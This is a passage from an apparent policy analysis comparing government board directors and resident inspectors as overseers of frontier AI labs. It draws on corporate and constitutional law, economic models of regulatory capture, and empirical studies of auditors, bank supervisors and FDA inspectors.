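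The people at risk couldn't challenge her choice, because the statute gives them no right to enforce the balance. Shareholders can sue over it only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. Even then, the law treats a director as having done her duty if she was informed and disinterested and her decision wasn't one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

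A Delaware ruling in July 2026 shows how much protection this gives. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was running short of cash. Its directors approved a rescue deal that let two lenders convert debt into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in the last funding round, in 2021. The deal could raise the lenders' combined stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors hadn't looked hard enough for a better offer.

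The Court of Chancery dismissed the case. It held that directors of a public benefit corporation don't have to seek the best price for shareholders when control changes hands. It also found that the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the company's public purpose or the other people affected. Although the case was about a financing deal, the same protection covers any decision that involves the balancing duty. A lab's directors could probably rely on it if they gave up profit for safety, but also if they put profit first and kept good minutes.

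OpenAI has a stricter rule. Its agreement with California requires the operating company's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. In the example, the directors could not count the $2 billion profit as a benefit to shareholders.

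The agreement also lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A lone government director would not have this veto. The committee's chair doesn't sit on the operating company's board, but, like a board observer, he can attend all of its meetings and receives its regular papers, along with any further information it gets on AI safety.

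These terms bring an OpenAI director's duty close to an inspector's, but enforcement is much weaker. California's attorney general can take a dispute to court, and his office can meet senior company staff every quarter, but the agreement doesn't place anyone on site. It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue, according to *Update* (2026), a review by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring. Releasing a model with known dangers surely qualifies, but giving most of the computing power to a product team and little to the people who monitor models might not, even though it could matter just as much.

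Directors of every Delaware company also have a duty to monitor it. In *Caremark* (1996), the Court of Chancery held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system to keep them informed about the company's compliance with the law. The Delaware Supreme Court strengthened this duty in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after contaminated Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. The court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead because, according to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, which was essential to the company's business.

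A government director could use *Marchand* to press for regular reports on dangerous-capability tests, since her colleagues could face a lawsuit if they never asked about them. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes amending corporate law to require a safety committee on the boards of AI startups. But the duty to monitor under *Marchand* mainly requires directors to find out about risks, so a board that read about the 1% chance of disaster and then approved a lawful release would probably have met it.

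### Competition law and the Constitution

One agency can inspect every lab without joining any of their boards, but a government with a director at each lab would sit on the boards of direct competitors. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, generally bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two large competing companies. The government could avoid this by appointing a different person to each board. American Action Forum's *AI*, a critique by a think tank that favours free markets, objects that these directors would all represent the same government and would have an incentive to manage the whole industry instead of helping their own firm compete.

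Section 8 of the Clayton Act probably doesn't forbid the government from putting a different director on each lab's board. Antitrust officials have argued that a private firm violates Section 8 if it sends different people to represent it on the boards of competing companies. But in 2004 the Supreme Court held that the US Postal Service was part of the federal government and so not subject to antitrust liability, and similar reasoning would probably apply here. Each director would still have to keep her own company's secrets from the other government directors.

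Coordination between labs could also benefit the public. If government directors persuaded several labs to delay a dangerous kind of training at the same time, none of them would have to fear falling behind the others. A regulator could get the same result by publicly ordering every lab to delay, without anyone sharing one lab's plans with another lab's board.

Government control of a board can also change a company's legal status. The constitutional right to free speech restricts the government, not private companies. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued the passenger railway Amtrak for rejecting his political advertisement. The Supreme Court ruled that Amtrak counted as part of the government in free speech cases because Congress had created it by a special law to pursue public goals and the government had kept permanent authority to appoint a majority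 of its directors.

A lab would be very different from Amtrak whether government directors held one board seat or half of them, because private founders set it up and the government would still lack a majority. A court could still treat a particular decision as the government's if officials had forced or strongly encouraged it. If a government director pressed a lab to make its chatbot refuse certain political questions, for example, users might have a free speech claim. An inspector could cause the same problem, but she would have less occasion to, because she doesn't help decide what the product does.

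The larger constitutional question for inspectors is the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, which protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer won't let them in. They can get one without evidence of wrongdoing, for instance by showing they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan. In closely regulated industries, the Court allows inspections without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest, the scheme wouldn't work without such inspections, and the law limits inspectors' discretion about as well as a warrant would.

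It is unclear whether courts would treat frontier AI as a closely regulated industry. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to include hotels and named only four industries that it had accepted, which were liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. AI labs have no comparable history of regulation. But the Court also noted that hotels don't pose a clear and significant risk to public welfare, and a government could argue that AI labs do. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court had said that an industry doesn't need a long history of regulation to qualify, and gave nuclear power as an example of a new industry with enormous safety problems.

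Congress could reduce the doubt by making inspection a condition of a licence, as it is for nuclear reactors. It could also let a lab take its objections to a judge before handing over disputed records. That would delay the inspector, so the law would need to stop the lab from deleting the records, and perhaps from releasing the model, until the judge ruled.

A government director mostly avoids the search problem because she reads the company's papers as a board member. The problem could still arise if the government had appointed her to gather evidence for prosecutors, since a court might then treat her requests for records as a search.

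## What economic theory predicts

An overseer can have strong legal rights but make little use of them. Economists have modelled several reasons for this, mostly for ordinary firms. The models suggest that inspectors and directors would tend to fail in different ways.

### The price of silence

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, modelled an organisation with three levels. A principal wants something done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent for the principal. In AI oversight, the principal is the government acting for the public, the agent is the lab, and the supervisor could be an inspector. Sometimes the supervisor finds proof of something the agent wants to hide. She can't forge proof, but she can claim to have found nothing, and the agent can pay her to do that. Tirole argued that such deals can greatly reduce both supervisors' effort and the flow of information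 within an organisation.

The principal can prevent the deal by making a report worth more to the supervisor than the agent's best offer. That gives a simple condition:

reward for reporting > agent's loss from the report × share of that loss that can reach the supervisor

The share is usually small. A lab that gave an inspector cash would risk prosecution, so the realistic payment is a well-paid job later, which nobody needs to promise explicitly. She can't be sure of getting the job, and the lab may not know whether she has earned it. According to *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004), the losses in such a deal vary with the amount at stake and how much each side dislikes risk, so any fixed percentage is a simplification.

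If an inspector's report would delay a release and cost the lab $500 million, and 1% of that could reach her as future pay (both figures are invented), the reward for reporting would have to exceed $5 million. Few governments would pay that much, and a reward that large could do harm. The supervisor in Tirole's model can't forge evidence, which is roughly true of an inspector who reads a test score. But whether the lab's test was too easy is a matter of judgement, and a $5 million reward would tempt her to judge harshly.

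The government could instead make silence less profitable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone discovers what the inspector left out. If that happens, the lab has no reason to reward her, and she loses the rest of her government salary, worth $1 million. Her expected gain from silence is 90% of $5 million minus 10% of $1 million, or $4.4 million. The table shows how that changes under four reforms, again with invented figures. The cooling-off period bans her from working for the lab for three years after she leaves government, and the chance that the job is still available halves each year. In the rows with three inspectors, all three see the same evidence, so the lab has to divide its offer among them. The chance of discovery also rises to 40%, because any one of them might report.

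| Arrangement | Value of the lab's offer to each inspector | Chance of discovery | Loss if discovered | Expected gain from silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | $5 million | 10% | $1 million | $4.4 million |
| One inspector on double salary | $5 million | 10% | $2 million | $4.3 million |
| One inspector with a three-year cooling-off period | $625,000 | 10% | $1 million | $462,500 |
| Three inspectors | $1.67 million | 40% | $1 million | $600,000 |
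| Three inspectors with a three-year cooling-off period | $208,000 | 40% | $1 million | −$275,000 |

Doubling the inspector's salary barely helps, because she receives it whether or not she reports and could lose it only if someone discovers that she stayed silent. A cooling-off period and extra inspectors reduce what the lab offers her for her silence. With both in place, she loses money by staying silent, so the government doesn't need to pay her a reward for reporting.

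Salary would matter more if discovery were more likely. The other two measures also have weaknesses that the table leaves out. A long cooling-off period could discourage good applicants, and three inspectors who share an office might agree to keep quiet.

A lab could also pay an inspector not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model. They found that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. This supports giving lab inspectors direct access to test logs. An inspector who has to negotiate for weeks to see each file can let an inquiry lapse without hiding anything, and direct access would leave her with less of an excuse to do so.

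A government director would be harder to bribe in one respect, because the other directors normally receive the same papers, so she can't hide a bad test result by herself. But the other directors are poor substitutes for the extra inspectors in the table, because they may want the release to go ahead as much as the managers do. A government that bans its inspectors from taking jobs at labs would have the same reason to ban its directors from taking fees or later jobs there.

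All of this assumes that the principal wants the truth. An agency under political pressure to help American labs grow might not welcome an inspector's report, and rewarding the inspector for honesty wouldn't change that.

### What managers choose to tell

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) deals with an overseer who is honest but depends on others for information. In their model, a board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. Telling the directors more improves their advice but also makes it easier for them to interfere with his plans. He therefore tells a tough board less, so shareholders can be better off with a board friendly to management.

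Suppose good advice on a project is worth $10 million to the chief executive, and he would lose $40 million if the board blocked the project because of what he told it. He gains from being open only if the chance of a block is below 25%. If that chance is 20%, he tells the board everything. If one new director raises it to 30%, he tells the board only what he is required to. These figures are invented too, but they show how a small increase in a board's willingness to block projects could cause a large loss of information.

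A government director has only one vote in about eleven, so managers would probably worry less about her vote than about whom she can call. Adams and Ferreira's model suggests that if Congress gave her an explicit right to brief a regulator, she could end up with less information to pass on. The other directors might also lose information, if managers put less in the papers that go to the whole board.

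A government director would be more likely to hear things early if she were useful to the managers. If she could arrange a briefing on foreign attempts to steal model weights, for example, they would have a reason to describe their security problems to her. An inspector usually has no advice to offer in return. If managers could tell an inspector as little as they liked, they would have even less reason to confide in her than in a director.

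Compulsory access matters a lot for inspectors. Under a rule like the NRC's, a lab's chief executive couldn't withhold an existing test log just because the inspector might use it against him. Adams and Ferreira's result therefore shouldn't hold for existing records that the inspector can find.

It could still hold for information that doesn't exist yet. Managers who expect a bad result might postpone the test, use an easier one, or discuss their doubts by phone instead of in writing. An inspector's right to read everything is less useful if the lab stops writing things down. The law could counter this by requiring certain tests and records and by letting the inspector run her own tests, but it can't easily make an engineer mention that a result looked odd.

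In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive controls what the board learns. An inspector has an advantage that the model leaves out, because many people inside a lab know about its problems and some may be willing to tell the inspector.

### Formal and real authority

A board that is told everything may still lack the time to understand it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information.

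In a simplified version of the model, a superior has the right to choose among several projects but doesn't know which is best. If she investigates and finds out, she chooses for herself. Otherwise, she accepts her subordinate's recommendation, as long as their interests are close enough that this is better than doing nothing. Suppose a board has the formal right to make every decision but understands only 20% of them well enough to choose for itself. Managers understand 90%, and whether they understand a decision is independent of whether the board does. In practice, the board makes 20% of the decisions and the managers make 72%, which is 90% of the remaining 80%. In the last 8%, nobody knows enough to act.

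Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that increase subordinates' real authority, including overloaded superiors and urgent decisions. Both are likely at a frontier lab. A board that meets every two months and has a few days to approve a release would probably accept the managers' recommendation most of the time. Requiring board approval for every release would give the government's directors a formal power they might seldom be able to use well.

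The same reasoning can work in a lone director's favour. If she has read the raw test results and her colleagues have read only the summary, they may defer to her, and her influence could be much greater than one vote in eleven. To gain that influence, she would need time, technical staff and a right to the underlying data, most of which an inspector already has.

An inspector could also have real authority without formal power. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block a release, but he couldn't study every model himself. He would presumably rely on the evaluators inside the labs, and in routine cases their recommendation might determine his decision. They would have less influence if he distrusted them, or if a lab's chief executive could phone him with a different account of the same tests.

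In this model, subordinates show more initiative when they have more real authority, so close control discourages it. If a lab's own safety researchers expect an agency to overrule them whatever they find, they have less reason to investigate difficult questions. The public depends on those investigations, since no outside team is likely to know the models as well. One way to reduce this problem is to let the agency intervene only in a defined set of decisions, such as starting the largest training runs or using a new model internally.

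### Cultural capture

The theories so far treat overseers as rational people who know what they want and go wrong because someone pays them or withholds information from them. The law professor James Kwak thinks this misses much of what happens between regulators and companies. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), he argues that an industry can also win over its regulators through shared identity, status and personal relationships.

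Kwak draws on studies in psychology and economics for each of these. People treat members of their own group better even when the groups are formed at random. In one study, participants offered more money to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the label was effectively random. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's productivity depended on the productivity of colleagues who worked directly behind her and could see her, unless their shifts rarely overlapped. None of these people was a regulator, so the studies show that such pressures exist but not how much they change official decisions.

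Relationships are probably the greatest danger for a resident inspector. She sees the lab's staff every day, and they can see what she does. A hostile report would make that daily contact unpleasant, even if she has no interest in working for the lab. She can also come to identify with the staff as she gets to know them. Kwak tells of an executive who mistook a bank regulator for a visitor from another agency. The regulator replied, "No, I'm one of you."

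A director spends much less time at the company than a resident inspector does, but she has a stronger claim to belong there because she sits on its board. Status may also affect her more, because the people she would have to oppose are the founders and investors on the board, some of them famous and very rich.

Kwak expects these influences to be stronger when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to study it, because people who can't evaluate an argument tend to rely on their opinion of the person making it. An inspector who can't tell whether a lab's new method for monitoring its models works may trust the researcher with the better reputation. Technical skill therefore partly protects inspectors against cultural capture, as well as helping them get information.

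The choice of recruits matters too. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, who often arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. People who think of themselves as safety specialists might resist a lab's outlook for longer than people who think of themselves as AI researchers on loan to the government. Higher pay could also help more here than it did in the table, by narrowing the gap in status between an inspector and the engineers she questions.

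### What it takes to prove capture

Cultural capture is hard to demonstrate because, as Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and data on regulators' social lives are hard to find. An official who adopts an industry's view may have found its arguments convincing, and those arguments may be right.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people allege capture far too readily. Under their definition, an industry captures regulation when it deliberately and repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and towards its own. To establish this, an accuser should

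- offer an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong,
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and
- show that the industry acted with the intention of causing the move, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

They apply the same standard to cultural capture. An industry that benefits from a decision, or had a motive to seek it, hasn't necessarily captured the regulator. For example, plant owners presumably welcomed the NRC's recent cut in baseline inspection hours. To call the cut capture, a critic would have to explain why the lost hours mattered to the public and show that the industry deliberately helped bring it about.

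Wallach, who reviewed the book, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and points out that perhaps no case meets it without controversy. The definition also leaves out some people the public would have good reason to worry about, such as an inspector who goes easy on a lab because she likes its researchers. She doesn't meet the third condition if the lab never tried to win her over. Carpenter and Moss's standard works well for accusing a particular agency of capture, but it is too strict for deciding on precautions, because rotating inspectors makes sense even if nobody can prove that the last one had become too friendly.

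Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture is a matter of degree. Weak capture reduces the benefit of regulation, while strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, or with a completely new system. They suspect that strong capture is much rarer. If that is true of AI inspectors, evidence that some had become too lenient would be a reason to change how they work, but wouldn't by itself show that the public should do without them.

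Co-optation requires yet another kind of evidence. In 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law creating a federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Critics have long quoted the letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested observer expected to happen. But the letter also shows why a company might welcome a weak overseer. A lab could value a government director because she reassured the public, even if the lab never changed her mind.

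### Predictions that evidence can test

Each account leads to predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Predictions about boards are especially hard to test because who sits on a board and what the board does affect each other, as Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach stress in a survey of the research. For example, if governments tend to put directors on the boards of companies already in trouble, those companies will look badly run whatever the directors do.

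| Account | Expected finding | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tirole on collusion | Overseers who could get industry jobs report fewer problems, especially when a report would be expensive for the company | Overseers who later join the industry were as tough as those who didn't |
| Adams and Ferreira on friendly boards | Managers tell a board less after it gains a director who is likely to interfere | Board papers stay as early and as detailed as before |
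| Aghion and Tirole on authority | Busy or poorly informed boards nearly always approve what managers propose | Such boards overrule managers as often as well-informed ones |
| Kwak on cultural capture | Overseers become more lenient the longer they work with a company, even if they don't want a job there | Leniency depends only on career prospects |

The accounts also conflict on whether to have several overseers. Tirole's condition favours several, because a company finds it harder to buy the silence of three people than of one. Yet Aghion and Tirole list having several superiors among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority. One plausible reason is that each superior leaves the checking to the others. Three inspectors who answer to one agency could avoid some of this, since their manager can assign each of them particular systems to check. A federal evaluator, a state auditor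 and a government director would have no common manager to divide the work.

The two models also differ on the effects of a tough overseer. In Tirole's model, the public gains from an overseer who reports everything, but in Adams and Ferreira's, managers respond to such an overseer by telling her less. This response should be a smaller problem for an inspector with compulsory access than for a director, which is the clearest theoretical reason to expect better information from inspection. That advantage depends on the law covering the tests and records that matter.

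The theories conflict most over how long an overseer should stay. Kwak's account suggests moving inspectors before they make close friends at a lab. Aghion and Tirole's suggests keeping them, because years of learning how a lab works give an inspector information, and with it real authority. If an inspector reports fewer problems in her sixth year than in her first, she may have become lenient, or the lab may have fixed what she found earlier. Her replacement's reports would help to show which happened. Quickly finding serious problems that had been there for years would support Kwak's view, while missing problems that her predecessor would have known to look for would support a longer stay.

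## Experiments and statistical studies

Researchers have tested several of these predictions on factories and banks, where they can count violations, bad loans and failures. The most reliable tests are randomised trials, in which chance decides which companies get a new kind of oversight. Natural experiments are the next most reliable. In these, a law or an office move changes the oversight of some companies for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. Nobody has done either kind of study on AI labs, so each result applies to them only if it carries over from another industry.

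### Auditors who don't depend on their clients

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants have to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state pollution regulator. Working with that regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants kept the existing system. At the others, the researchers made four changes:

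- They chose the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a common pool. Plants under the old system reported paying about $480.
- They sent a second team, unannounced, to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings came close to the second team's.

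Towards the end of the trial, they sent second teams to some plants under the old system to check how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors hired by the plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They tended to report figures just under the limit, and some had probably measured nothing, since the usual fee didn't cover the cost of taking the readings. The table compares the two systems. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

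| Measure | Plant hires and pays the auditor | Auditor assigned, paid from a pool and checked |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings that the second team found in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between auditors and second team in the share of all readings within the limit | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The reform therefore didn't succeed just by attracting more honest auditors. This fits Tirole's account of why supervisors stay silent.

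About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The average also depends on a few extreme readings at plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

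The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every plant in the reformed group. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, paying auditors from a common pool does little if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor. Honest reports also mattered because the regulator acted on evidence. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

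The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act and the auditors in the White House accord would start out much like Gujarat's old auditors, because the labs would hire them. Congress could instead assign verifiers from a licensed list, pay them from a levy on all the labs, and have a second team repeat some of their tests. Repeating a test might be easier than in Gujarat, since a saved copy of a model stays the same while a plant's emissions change from day to day.

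A second team could catch a verifier who had invented a test score. It would help less in deciding whether a lab's safeguards were good enough, because two honest teams might disagree. A bonus for agreement could then encourage verifiers to give the answer they expected from the other team.

### Where extra inspections go

Gujarat's regulator also sends its own inspectors to plants. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, report a trial that ran alongside the one on auditors. They doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the extra visits to be spread randomly among those plants. Compliance rose only slightly.

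Duflo and colleagues suspected that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, half get less than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may get ten. The researchers used the trial's data to model these choices. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, because the trial didn't directly compare the two kinds of inspection.

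The result favours an inspector who can choose what to look at. A law that required the same list of tests for every model might lead to a lot of inspection but little extra safety if the problem was in a project the list didn't cover. The effect of the NRC's cut in baseline hours would also depend on which inspections the agency dropped.

However, discretion also lets an inspector choose what not to inspect. The trial on auditors suggests that her agency could limit this risk by letting her follow her own judgement most of the time and sending someone else to check a random sample of the systems she had skipped. Even though the Gujarat regulator targeted its inspections well, they left it poorly informed about how much the plants polluted, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

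### Banks with more and fewer supervisors

It is hard to measure the effect of bank supervision because supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them, so a simple comparison could make supervision look harmful. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using differences between American supervisory districts. The largest banks in each district get extra attention, even after allowing for their size, complexity and risk. A medium-sized bank can therefore be a priority in a district of small banks, while a similar bank gets less attention in a district with several very large ones.

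Hirtle and colleagues matched banks of this kind. Those that got more attention from supervisors made less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less when the industry did badly. They didn't grow more slowly or earn lower profits, but their shareholders got lower returns, in proportion to the lower risk, as Hirtle and colleagues explained in a 2016 summary. This is some evidence that closer supervision doesn't have to hold a company back. But the matched banks may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't measure, and because the study measured attention in hours, it can't show which of the supervisors' activities made the difference.

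A more dramatic case involved savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which specialised in mortgage lending. In the 1980s, federally chartered thrifts all followed the same national rules, but regional offices supervised them. One district's office was in Little Rock, Arkansas, until Texas politicians got it moved to their state. Of the 48 people in its supervision department, 37 refused to relocate and left, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*. Two field agents then had to watch almost 500 thrifts.

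Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, compared thrifts that lost their examiners with others under the same rules. The thrifts that lost examiners made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital to absorb losses. They became more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close them once they were insolvent.

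Kandrac and Schlusche found that the extra risk-taking stopped after the national thrift regulator sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from across the country in 1986. They didn't find the same pattern among similar institutions that had a different supervisor, which makes the loss of examiners a much better explanation than a regional boom and bust.

The thrifts' rules stayed the same throughout. A strict AI safety law could fail in the same way if the agency responsible for it couldn't hire or keep enough people who understood the models. The episode is weaker evidence on how many inspectors a lab needs, since it compares ordinary supervision with almost none. It also doesn't show whether examiners should be based inside the companies.

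Studies of office closures address physical presence more directly. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela followed banks after an American regulator closed the field offices that supervised them. The banks paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their own capital and lent more than similar banks at the same time and place, all of which raised their risk of failure. Gopalan and colleagues concluded that the benefits of local supervision outweighed any conflict of interest from supervisors getting too close to the banks, which is a concern among regulators.

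Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage found much the same in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*. Banks that had lost their local regulatory office had larger loan losses and failed more often during the financial crisis, in 2008 and 2009. The researchers attribute the difference to nearby supervisors making banks set money aside for bad loans sooner, limiting large payouts and giving advice that improves returns for a given level of risk.

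Managers in Adams and Ferreira's model confide in a board that can help them. Lim and colleagues' result suggests that a skilled supervisor can also help managers. An inspector who has seen how several labs protect their model weights might get more candid answers from a lab that wants to improve its security, as long as she doesn't reveal another company's secrets.

Regulators don't choose which offices to close at random, so the affected banks may already have differed from the others. The examiners also worked from a regional field office, not from the bank. If distance mattered, the studies can't show whether that was because examiners talked with bankers less often or because they had to travel to see paper records. The first problem could also arise at an AI lab, but remote access to the lab's logs would remove much of the second.

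Hirtle and her co-authors worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and Kandrac and Schlusche at the Federal Reserve Board. Both institutions supervise banks and presumably have an interest in evidence that supervision works. Gopalan and colleagues, who worked at a university, found effects in the same direction, which makes it less likely that this interest explains the Federal Reserve researchers' findings.

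### Lenient agencies

Even if supervision works on average, some supervisors may be much softer than others. A 1994 law created a good test of this by letting state and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule was fixed in advance, so neither agency could choose to examine a bank when it was doing unusually well or badly. After each full examination, the examiners rated the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

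In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) studied examiners' ratings of banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly undid this by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where an examiner has the most room for judgement. Under federal examiners, banks also admitted to more bad loans and held more capital.

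Leniency seems to have done harm. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay government rescue money after the financial crisis. These are correlations, and lenient states may have had weaker banks for other reasons. But the gap between a bank's state and federal ratings also helped to predict whether that bank would later get into severe trouble.

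State bank examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when their agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues looked for evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of getting jobs there, and found none. The leniency seems to have come from the agencies' priorities and limited resources. A state that relies on AI companies for jobs and tax revenue could put similar pressure on its own auditors. A federal agency would be less exposed to one state's economy, but it could face the same pressure from a White House that wanted faster national growth.

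The study also bears on whether several overseers are better than one. When the law had regulators take turns instead of overseeing jointly, supervision became more lenient than when the tougher regulator was always present. If a federal evaluator and a California auditor took turns at a lab, the stricter one might lose influence in the same way. Keeping both on site all the time would avoid this but make more work for the lab.

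The banks in the study were mostly small, and only those with one of the two best ratings could join the rotation. Agarwal and colleagues compared agencies, so they didn't test whether an individual examiner becomes more lenient as she gets to know a bank.

### Inspectors who come back

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, tested the effect of familiarity on individual investigators, using records of Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visits to medical device plants. The data cover 4,767 inspections and 2,863 later product recalls at 2,244 plants over seven years, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from INFORMS, the professional association that published the study.

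Inspections predicted future recalls well when the investigator was new to the plant. A good result from an investigator who had been there before was weaker evidence that the plant would avoid a recall. The risk of a recall also rose with each return visit, whatever the result.

| Investigator's visit to the same plant | Inspections | Risk of a later recall, compared with a first visit |
|---|---|---|
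| First | 3,197 | – |
| Second | 1,285 | 21% higher |
| Third | 171 | 57% higher |

Recalls help distinguish a lenient inspector from an improved plant. A plant that had fixed its faults should have fewer recalls, but these plants had more.

An appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* gives some evidence that the FDA wasn't simply sending the same investigators back to the worst plants. A plant's recent recalls and last inspection result didn't predict whether it would get a familiar investigator. Plants with products that needed the strictest kind of approval did get familiar investigators more often, but the researchers adjusted for product type. The pattern also held when they compared visits by the same investigator, so it didn't arise just because careless investigators made more return visits.

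The appendix also casts some doubt on the obvious explanation, that investigators grow lenient with plants they know. Investigators who knew a plant were about as likely as newcomers to give it the worst result, the one that calls for official action. If they had become generally lenient, they should have given that result less often. Siemsen suggested that plant managers relax their standards when they know who is coming. Familiar investigators might also look in the same places each time and miss new problems. On Kwak's account, investigators grow more lenient, so the study supports his worry about familiarity more than his explanation for it.

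The recall risk seems to depend heavily on who made the previous visit. It was about 22% higher when an investigator returned straight after her own visit, and about 40% lower when she returned after a colleague had inspected the plant in between. The second figure is uncertain because it rests on only 423 visits, but it suggests a compromise between Kwak's case for rotating inspectors and Aghion and Tirole's case for keeping people who know the company. A lab inspector could leave for a year while a colleague takes over, then return with her knowledge of the lab intact.

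Ball and colleagues projected that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 device recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel costs. The projection assumes that familiarity causes the extra recalls, which a study without random assignment can't prove. It also concerns investigators who visit occasionally, whereas a resident inspector sees a company's staff every day. That daily contact could make familiarity more dangerous or give her enough knowledge to make up for it. The study therefore can't settle whether the NRC was wrong to let residents stay for ten years instead of seven.

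*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found a similar pattern among private auditors who check working conditions in factories that supply international brands. In nearly 17,000 audits, auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had been to the factory before, when the factory rather than the buyer paid for the audit, and when the team had less training. The factories could have improved between visits, so the familiarity result is weaker evidence than the FDA study's. The payment result agrees with the Gujarat trial, and the training result supports the view that skill protects an overseer's judgement.

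### The revolving door

Evidence from banking gives little support to the prediction of Tirole's model that overseers who hope for industry jobs will hide problems. *Inconsistent Regulators* reported a negative result. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used published CVs to track moves between American bank regulators and private employers, and found that more examiners left for the private sector in periods of intense enforcement. If examiners were trading leniency for jobs, one would expect fewer of them to leave in those periods.

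Lucca and his co-authors think this fits a "schooling" explanation better. Banks hire former regulators for their knowledge of the rules, and that knowledge is worth more when regulators enforce the rules strictly. An ambitious examiner might then help her career more by showing how many problems she can find than by ignoring them. She might also have a reason to favour complicated rules, because they make her expertise more valuable.

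Given these results, the case for a long cooling-off period is less certain than it appeared in the earlier example, which used invented figures. Lucca and his co-authors also found that regulators had trouble keeping staff, especially the better educated, which makes the effect of a cooling-off period on recruitment more worrying. But the data show overall flows of staff, so an individual could have softened a report for a particular bank without changing the totals. The temptation may also be greater in AI, because few companies can offer an inspector a job in frontier AI, and one report could affect a release worth far more than most decisions about a small bank.

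### Outsiders on a board

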